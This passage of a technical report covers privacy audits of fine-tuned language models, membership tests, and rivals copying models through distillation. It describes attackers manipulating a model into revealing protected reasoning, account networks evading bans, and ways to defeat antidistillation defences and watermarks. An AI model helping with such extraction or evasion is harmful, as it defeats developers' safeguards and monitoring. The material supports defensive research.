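If μ is 2.33, then α is 0.01 and β is 0.5. Ignoring δ, the second expression gives log 50, or about 3.9, which would contradict a developer's claim that ε = 2.

Audits like this can catch errors that a mathematical proof can't, because the proof may be right while the program has a bug, such as a rounding error or a badly managed source of random numbers.

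Measured error rates are uncertain, so auditors use the upper end of each rate's confidence interval. In the traditional method, each guess needs its own training run, because the usual formulas for these intervals require independent trials. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and gets the same error rates. The upper confidence limits are about 1.8 per cent for α and 53 per cent for β, which reduces the lower bound on ε from 3.9 to 3.2. Even if every guess were right, 2,000 runs could not give a lower bound above about 5.6.

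A differential privacy guarantee weakens with every copy of a record, so a lower bound of 3.9 on ε from canaries planted ten times would not contradict a claim of ε = 1 per record.

### One training run instead of thousands

Mitchell and colleagues' fine-tuning run took four hours on 32 specialised chips, or 128 chip-hours. Two thousand such runs would take 256,000. Steinke and colleagues proposed a much cheaper method in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), which Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, describe step by step:

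1. The auditor prepares many canaries and randomly plants half of them.
2. The developer trains one model.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were planted and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and finds the values of ε that are too small to explain so many.

With δ = 0, an auditor can't do better than if each guess were independently right with probability exp(ε) ÷ (1 + exp(ε)). At ε = 1, that probability is 73 per cent, so getting 95 of 100 guesses right would be almost impossible. An auditor who did so could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at least about 2.2. If all 100 guesses were right, that lower bound would be about 3.5.

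These savings come with a weaker bound. Canaries in the same model affect one another, so the guesses aren't independent, and the calculation has to allow for this. Xiang and colleagues note that Steinke and colleagues' method doesn't give a tight bound for any guarantee with δ above zero, which includes DP-SGD. It can even fail to give a useful bound. A later method plants one canary from each pair, and the auditor guesses which one, but this bound isn't tight either. Xiang and colleagues report getting a tight bound for several standard private algorithms by accounting for how the auditor selects the most confident guesses.

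Other researchers have tried to improve the canaries. Boglioni and colleagues optimised canaries on a small image classifier and found that these canaries in some cases more than doubled the lower bound for larger private models. They didn't test language models. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that are easy to detect and interfere little with each other, but still finds that auditing with one run performs worse than auditing with many.

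Developers can get stronger results than outsiders because they can observe training as well as the finished model. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes a one-run audit that adds up signals from each canary throughout training, and reports a clear advantage over earlier methods.

### Why a low estimate doesn't prove safety

An audit gives a lower bound on ε, so if the estimate is 0.5, the true value could be 0.5 or 50. The estimate may be low because the model leaks little, or because the auditor used too few canaries, the wrong kind of canary or a weak attack.

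Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated this with a 1-billion-parameter model trained with very little noise. Its formal guarantee was practically worthless, with a μ in the hundreds even under favourable assumptions. With each canary appearing once, every older kind gave an estimate below 1.35, and only the model-written canaries gave a higher one. An auditor using any of the older kinds would have found no concerning leak.

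Canary scores can also be a poor guide to which records an attacker could extract. Noor and colleagues tested this on models trained without noise, from which they had extracted 3,613 canaries in 19,200 attempts. An extracted canary had a higher exposure score than one that was not extracted 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For Window-Based Comparison, a recent membership test, the figure was 54 per cent, although in a separate audit that test had distinguished planted from unplanted canaries with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. A developer who wants to know whether someone could recover a phone number therefore has to try to extract phone numbers.

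### Membership tests for preference comparisons

Canaries measure leakage of invented records. A membership test can check whether a real record was in the training data, but the tester must already have the record. Tests designed for pre-training data often barely beat guessing, because the datasets are huge and models are trained on most of the text only about once. Post-training datasets are smaller and developers often make several passes over them, so membership is easier to detect.

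Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed PREMIA for preference comparisons. It compares the trained model with a reference model, such as the version from before preference training. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the score is

P(y₁ | x) ÷ P₀(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x) ÷ P₀(y₂ | x)

where P is the trained model's probability and P₀ is the reference model's. If training made the housing lawyer's preferred letter ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the score is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A high score suggests that the comparison was in the training data. PREMIA can also test each response separately, using one ratio.

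Feng and colleagues tested it on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and on film reviews. The table gives AUCs.

| Data and model | Training method | Preferred response | Rejected response | Whole comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews, Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
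| Film reviews, Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | DPO | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | PPO | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The low results for PPO fit Pappu and colleagues' finding that using a reward model greatly reduces memorisation. On Stack Exchange, PPO's answers also received a higher average reward than DPO's.

The film-review task was easier. It rewarded positive reviews, and Mistral-7B identified the preferred response more than 90 per cent of the time after a fifth of one pass through the training data. A model that can follow a simple rule like this has less need to memorise individual comparisons.

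PREMIA needs the full text of the comparison, token probabilities and a suitable reference model, though the reference doesn't have to be an exact match. When Feng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model using a related 3-billion-parameter model as the reference, the AUC on Stack Exchange comparisons was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the matching reference. So a company that fine-tunes a public model can't rely on hiding its own intermediate versions to prevent this test.

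### Membership tests for reinforcement-learning prompts

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly raise the probability of any fixed text, so Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, look instead at how similar a model's solutions to the same task are. These solutions become more alike as training repeatedly reinforces successful attempts at that task.

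The Min-kNN Distance test samples 32 solutions from the model for each prompt. It calculates the edit distance between every pair, divides it by the length of the longer solution, and finds each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour. The score is the average of the ten smallest of these nearest-neighbour distances. A low score suggests that the model trained on the prompt.

The tester needs only the prompt and the model's text replies. The test took 6.65 seconds per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.43 seconds for a simple test of probabilities. Limiting repeated sampling would make the test harder for an outsider to run.

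Across eight models, the test's AUC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the best older test. Zhang and colleagues tried paraphrasing the prompts on only one model, and its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71. The test also worked on a model distilled from another model's reasoning, with an AUC of 0.76 for prompts used in the distillation. But an average of 0.70 is too low to show with confidence that any particular question was in the training data.

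### When the two groups differ from the start

A membership test is valid only if the training records and the comparison records would be indistinguishable to a model trained on neither. Many published tests don't meet this condition. Suppose all the tenants' letters in the training set date from 2023, and the comparison letters date from 2026, after a change in the law. A program that looks for references to the new law could separate the groups almost perfectly without using the model.

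In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested four publicly released models using training prompts from each model's own dataset. They took the 300 comparison prompts from other collections, including recent competition problems and a set meant to be harder than a school olympiad qualifier. Models may produce more varied solutions to harder problems whether or not they trained on them, so the AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

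Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. Zhang and colleagues trained a model themselves and counted short pieces of reasoning that recurred across its solutions to the same prompt. After 50 training steps, they counted 856 for training prompts and 840 for other prompts. After 200 steps, the counts were 4,673 and 3,476. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of prompts would not easily explain, on its own, why the gap grew.

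They also tested four models whose training data they controlled, and got AUCs between 0.57 and 0.80. But each test used only 100 prompts, so the AUC of 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

A developer can avoid the problem by assigning records to the two groups at random before training starts, as in the coverage test in the previous section. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't control what the developer trains on. They can at least check whether a classifier can separate the two groups from the text alone, and whether the membership test can separate them using a version of the model from before that training. If either can, the groups probably differed from the start.

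### Membership tests for on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation is a newer way to train a model on private answers without making it copy them. A student model writes its own answer to a prompt. At each token, a teacher model that is also given a reference answer computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, the teacher might be given the housing lawyer's letter, while the student is given only the tenant's question.

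A student model can leak information about training records even when a standard test detects almost none. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on the same small maths model and records. The standard test, which uses the student's probability for the reference answer, got an AUC of 0.52, barely above chance. Their own test, Leaky, reached 0.92.

Leaky samples eight answers from the student, with both the question and the reference answer in the prompt. It then removes the reference answer and calculates the probability of each token in these new answers. It does the same with eight comparison models, trained in the same way on similar data without the record. For each token, it calculates

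d = log P(token, student) − highest log P(token, comparison models)

A positive value means the student gives the token a higher probability than any comparison model does. Only about 7 per cent of tokens in the maths test had positive values, so an ordinary average would have hidden the signal. Leaky counts positive values in full, gives negative ones a small weight, and averages the results.

Lu and colleagues tested 15 student models across maths, medical questions and programming, using 512 training records and 512 other records for each. Leaky's average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older test on each student. Leaky identified between 21 and 74 per cent of the training records at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. The standard test did little better than chance on the maths records, which also suggests that the two groups did not differ much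 to begin with.

In its main form, the attack requires the complete record, token probabilities and considerable knowledge of how the developer trained the student. A text-only version had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85. It gives the student the beginning of an answer and checks whether the student's next token is the expected one, using a separate query for every token. Testing one record with eight 500-token answers would take 4,000 queries.

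The comparison models don't need data from exactly the same source. When Lu and colleagues trained them on a different maths dataset, the AUCs for the five maths students were still between 0.72 and 0.88.

LoRA reduced the leak but did not remove it, and AUCs in the three subjects were still 0.65 to 0.79. Adding differential privacy at ε of about 8 lowered the AUCs to between 0.49 and 0.51, but it also removed most of the benefit of training. The student's gain in maths fell from 5 percentage points with full fine-tuning to 1.7, and its gain on medical questions fell from 4 points to almost nothing.

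### What an audit costs

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the model the developer intends to release, because testing a separate model may miss leaks in the real one. But the released model is then trained on the canaries. Planting 3,000 of them ten times each replaced 6.4 per cent of the training data. The model became worse at predicting ordinary emails when the data included many copies of canaries generated at a temperature of 2 or above. Canaries also made the emails it generated less like real ones.

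A developer can use fewer canaries, though this makes the estimate less precise. It can also keep canaries out of the released model by adding them only to the training data of a second model with the same settings, but this requires another training run. *Unmasking the Secret Code* uses a model trained without canaries as a control to measure how much they affect performance.

The table gives approximate computing costs for one audit of Gemma 3 12B, based on Mitchell and colleagues' figures.

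| Step | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with canaries | 128 |
| Testing the fine-tuned model | 5 |
| Generating 100,000 synthetic emails | 800 |
| Training a second model on them | 128 |
| Testing the second model | 5 |

Testing a model that already contains canaries therefore takes little compute. Auditing synthetic data roughly doubles the compute needed for training. That excludes generating the data, which a developer who wants to release it has to do anyway. Leaky needs eight extra training runs, although four gave most of the benefit in nearly all the tests.

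An audit also takes staff time. Someone has to write a suitable prompt for the canaries, check that the planted and unplanted groups are alike, choose settings for any extra models, and keep a record of which canaries the developer planted. If unplanted canaries enter a later stage of training by mistake, the developer needs new canaries and another training run.

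## If no record can be extracted, can a rival still copy what the dataset taught?

A rival can probably copy much of what a dataset taught by training a model on the finished model's answers, even if none of those answers reproduces a record. Developers can make this slower and more expensive, but none of the defences tested so far reliably prevents it.

### Retraining on extracted data

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the text they extracted from OLMo 2 could replace the original dataset. They trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model on the real SFT data and another on about 930,000 samples, which they had extracted by prompting with the opening of the chat template and then cleaned with Gemini 2.5. The table gives the scores in per cent.

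| Test | Real data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, mixed reasoning problems | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH, competition maths | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 59.5 | 59.2 |

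The model trained on extracted data averaged 49.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 for the other model, although its training set had only about two-thirds as many tokens. It scored 4.7 points higher on GSM8K and 15.9 points lower on following precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their samples contained too few examples of precise instruction-following, and suggest filling such gaps with purpose-made data. A rival could do the same and pay only for the data it couldn't extract.

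The comparison omits the base model's scores, so it can't show how much of the fine-tuning benefit the second model recovered. Both models had the same knowledge from pre-training, which may explain why their MMLU scores are so close. The GSM8K result also suggests that the samples contained more than copied records, since a partial copy of a dataset shouldn't teach more than the dataset itself. Gemini may have removed poor examples. The samples may also have come from a model that was better at maths, as the main extraction experiment used the 13-billion-parameter version.

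The team got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 of Open-Reasoner-Zero's maths questions, drew 100,000 samples from the trained model, and used Gemini to remove invalid, incomplete or incorrect ones. A fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B, trained only on 57,000 of the remaining samples, did about as well as the first model on four maths benchmarks. But they didn't train a third copy on unrelated maths questions for comparison, so any reasonable set of questions might have worked.

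An attacker who recovers only questions can get answers by asking the model. Furukawa and Oprea tested this in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They collected an average of 1,000 replies per topic and kept the 5,040 extracted questions that most resembled the real ones. They had the target model answer these questions and trained a fresh copy of its base model on the results. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how much wording a model's answers share with reference answers.

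| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.0 | 9.9 |
| Student, nothing planted | 30.3 | 27.9 |
| Student, with planted records | 31.0 | 28.5 |
| Target model | 32.5 | 28.5 |

Without planted records, the students recovered 74 per cent of the target's improvement for Qwen and 97 per cent for Llama. The conditions were favourable because Furukawa and Oprea chose the questions by comparing them with the private originals, which a real attacker couldn't do. On a different measure, perplexity, the same Llama student recovered only about half of the improvement, and neither measure shows whether the maths is right.

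### Is distillation a form of data extraction?

Barbero and colleagues argue that distillation is partly an indirect way of training on the original dataset. A fine-tuned model reproduces some of the records it was trained on, so a rival who trains on enough of its outputs will also train on some of those copies. This can happen even if the rival isn't trying to extract anything.

The argument is sound, but it does not show how much of the rival's gain comes from the copies. A model can also write good answers to new questions, and a student model can learn from those too. If a tenant asks about a collapsed ceiling, the answer may draw on what the model learned from the housing lawyer's letters without repeating any of them.

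The evidence so far suggests that copies explain only part of the gain. With planted records and the same number of queries, Furukawa and Oprea extracted 19 per cent of the maths questions almost word for word, yet the student recovered 82 per cent of Qwen's improvement. This isn't conclusive, because many of the other questions may have been looser copies.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorised text a student model inherits from its teacher. They fine-tuned the teacher, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, on a million web texts. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the same texts, and trained a baseline model of the same size on the texts without the teacher. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. The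 student had memorised only 18 of these, or 0.9 per cent.

Students learned much more of the teacher's general skill, at least in some models. With OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the student closed 78 per cent of the perplexity gap between the ordinary small model and the teacher, but only 19 per cent with Pythia.

These students trained on the teacher's own dataset, which a rival would not have. A rival who sees only text would also have to train on the teacher's written outputs instead of its probabilities. In Borkar and colleagues' tests, training on written outputs passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. If the same ratio held for the Pythia result, the student would still memorise only about 2.5 per cent of those passages.

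A developer could separate the two sources of gain with an experiment. It would draw a large set of outputs from its model, mark the ones that reproduce a training record, and train identical students on three sets of equal size:

1. the original records
2. a random sample of the outputs, including any copies
3. the same sample, with each copy replaced by an output on the same topic that isn't a copy

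Suppose the original records raise the student's test score by 20 points, the random sample by 16 and the sample without copies by 14. Copies then account for only two of the 16 points, so preventing extraction would barely hinder a rival. If the sample without copies instead raised the score by only four points, preventing extraction would protect most of the dataset's value. The replacements for the copies should match them in length and difficulty, because models mostly reproduce stock problems and removing those could change what the student practises.

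### The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

Developers already treat distillation as a practical threat. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain "protected reasoning", the text in which a model works through a task before answering. A rival could use this text as post-training data because it amounts to a set of worked demonstrations, even though it isn't a record from a post-training dataset.

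OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The two-day figures average four prompts per user, so a cap on each account would have achieved little, and the pattern became visible only across accounts.

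The attackers manipulated the model into writing out protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed a flaw that let users carry protected reasoning from one conversation to another. It attributed a core part of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this.

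### Hiding the reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a broader approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In its experiment on whether hiding exact reasoning is worthwhile, student models trained on exact reasoning for coding and defensive security tasks outperformed those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

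OpenAI also reports that its newer models are much harder to trick. Attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026). These rates may not hold against another new method, because OpenAI tested with six attack models and the July campaign used a method that OpenAI described as novel.

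*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models display. It also cites a method that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from a summary and an answer. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect records whose value lies in the answer, such as good letters to landlords, because a rival needs only the letters.

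Hiding tokens makes it harder for honest users to check a model's work. O'Shei argues that these users pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

### Detecting the accounts

Developers can also look for groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes using IP addresses, request metadata and other signs to attribute campaigns to particular companies. In one campaign, which Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

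That campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, and in some of them Claude graded answers against a rubric, acting as a reward model. A rival could use such grades to copy the judgements a developer paid for in its preference data, without recovering any of the comparisons themselves.

Bans slow distillation campaigns but don't necessarily end them. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to DoNews. That figure doesn't show how much data the attackers collected before the bans or how many of the accounts belonged to honest users.

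Slowing a campaign can still help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains. How much slowing helps depends on the target. Barbero and colleagues used 930,000 samples to copy a general-purpose dataset, while Furukawa and Oprea needed only 5,040 questions for a narrow one.

Detection also has to distinguish misuse from ordinary work, because a business that generates thousands of answers to test its own product may look much like an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that even the US agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 described distillation as a legitimate technique.

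### Making outputs poor training material

Some defences change a model's outputs so that they remain useful to readers but teach a student less. Antidistillation sampling does this one token at a time. The developer runs a small stand-in for the rival's student alongside its own model and uses it to estimate how much each possible next token would interfere with the student's learning. The program then chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

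exp(log P(token) ÷ τ + λΔ)

P is the model's own probability, τ is the temperature, Δ is the estimated interference and λ sets the strength of the defence. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes results in which a setting that reduced the model's own accuracy by about 20 per cent reduced the student's by about 40 per cent, leaving the student worse than before distillation. Honest users would also have received noticeably worse answers.

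Those results assume the student trains on every output equally. Allouah and colleagues tested a student that gives more weight to useful outputs. It estimates the value v of each output, meaning how much a small training step on that output would reduce the student's error on a separate set of problems. It then weights the output in proportion to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is. With η = 1, an output with a value of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a value of 0. Some of the altered outputs were easy to discount, including one that repeated "raiding" over and over.

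On two sets of maths problems, selective students reached about 50 per cent higher accuracy than ordinary ones against the best existing defences. Allouah and colleagues call this a lower bound on the leak, because a real attacker could also send new queries. Their simpler defence combines the model's probabilities with the stand-in student's. On GSM8K, generation takes about 1.6 times as long as normal with this defence and 2.9 times as long with the strongest existing one, and an AI judge preferred the reasoning produced under the simpler defence. The two defences' protection against selective students differed less than earlier tests had suggested.

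Removing material may work better than distorting it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a defence that deletes ten key sentences from each piece of reasoning. The researchers simulated an attacker who asks each question several times and keeps the best reply. This tactic raised the student model's accuracy by about three percentage points against antidistillation sampling, but didn't help against deletion. But honest readers would also lose the ten sentences that best explain the answer.

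*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering the style of the reasoning instead. A paraphrasing program failed to undo the harm to student models, but the paper describes rewriting by a capable language model as a more realistic attack. Such a model might restore an ordinary style without having to recover any missing content.

A developer could alter outputs only for accounts it suspects, which would spare most customers. Any honest customer it suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

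### Facts about the dataset as a whole

A model can also reveal facts about its dataset that no single record contains, such as the mix of topics. An attacker asks the model for many examples and counts how often each topic appears. If a model trained on tenants' questions generates questions of which 30 per cent concern repairs, the training data may have a similar share. A rival could use this to decide what data to buy.

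A rival may still be able to estimate proportions in the dataset, such as the share of patients who are female. Researchers call this property inference, and differential privacy gives limited protection against it because one record barely affects a proportion. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested it on models they had fine-tuned on medical conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were female. When a model had trained on questions as well as answers, counting female patients in its output gave an estimate that was off by 3.5 percentage points on average. When it had trained only on answers, the estimate was off by 18 points, worse than always guessing 50 per cent.

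In June 2026, the same team proposed a defence that needs no access to the original data. After fine-tuning, the model writes sample conversations, and a classifier labels each patient's gender. The developer then uses DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to move the share of women towards a public target, here 50 per cent. The table gives the attacker's average error in percentage points for models trained on questions and answers. In the second attack, the attacker trains comparison models on datasets with known proportions, then uses word frequencies to estimate the proportion in the original data.

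| Defence | Counting attack | Word-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Attacker always guesses 50 per cent | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The defence stopped the counting attack but only weakened the word-frequency attack. It barely affected accuracy, at least on a second dataset, of medical calculations. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy there from 17 to 37 per cent, and it stayed at about 37 per cent with either version of the defence. Rebalancing the training data instead reduced accuracy to 35 per cent.

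The developer has to decide in advance which facts to hide, and a target too close to the true figure can help the attacker. In one test, 5.1 per cent of the records concerned mental disorders and the target was 5 per cent. DPO reduced the attacker's error from 2.9 percentage points to 0.6, making the estimate more accurate than it was with no defence. The developer should therefore choose the target independently of what its data contains.

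### Proving that a rival trained on the outputs

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to detect it with a watermark. One common kind uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker form of the same bias.

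*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how to test a suspected student. If its training had nothing to do with the key and half the vocabulary is green at each step, about half of its tokens should be green. Suppose the developer collects n tokens and a share f of them is green. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a share that high without copying is at most

exp(−2n(f − 0.5)²)

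If 52 per cent of 10,000 tokens are green, the probability of this happening by chance is at most about one in 3,000. With only 1,000 tokens, the limit for the same share is 45 per cent, which is too high to count as evidence. A developer can test open models more precisely because it can read their token probabilities.

Watermarks carry over from teacher to student in practice. *TextSeal* (2026) had a teacher write reasoning with three different watermarks and detected all three in the students, well beyond the usual threshold for significance. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to rivals who collect only scores, as in the alleged use of Claude as a reward model. It adjusted the scores according to a secret code, which gave students a detectable preference for certain answer formats and solution strategies. The mark was still detectable after further training, but targeted removal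 weakened it.

But watermarks don't always survive copying. *Watermark Basins* (2026) cites research that found this, and instead tests whether a suspect model shares private knowledge of the owner's data.

Canaries in the training data are less useful against distillation, because a canary reaches the rival's model only if the developer's model writes it out and the rival trains on that output. Borkar and colleagues found that student models inherited very little of what only their teacher had memorised. Canaries are better evidence that someone obtained the dataset itself, for example in a breach. In that case, the developer can test the rival's model for the canaries as it would audit its own.

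A detected watermark shows that a model was trained on the developer's outputs, or on text derived from them, but not who collected those outputs. Customers post chatbot answers online, and a rival could collect them along with ordinary web pages. A developer could strengthen its case by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects, since text posted by other customers wouldn't carry that key's watermark.
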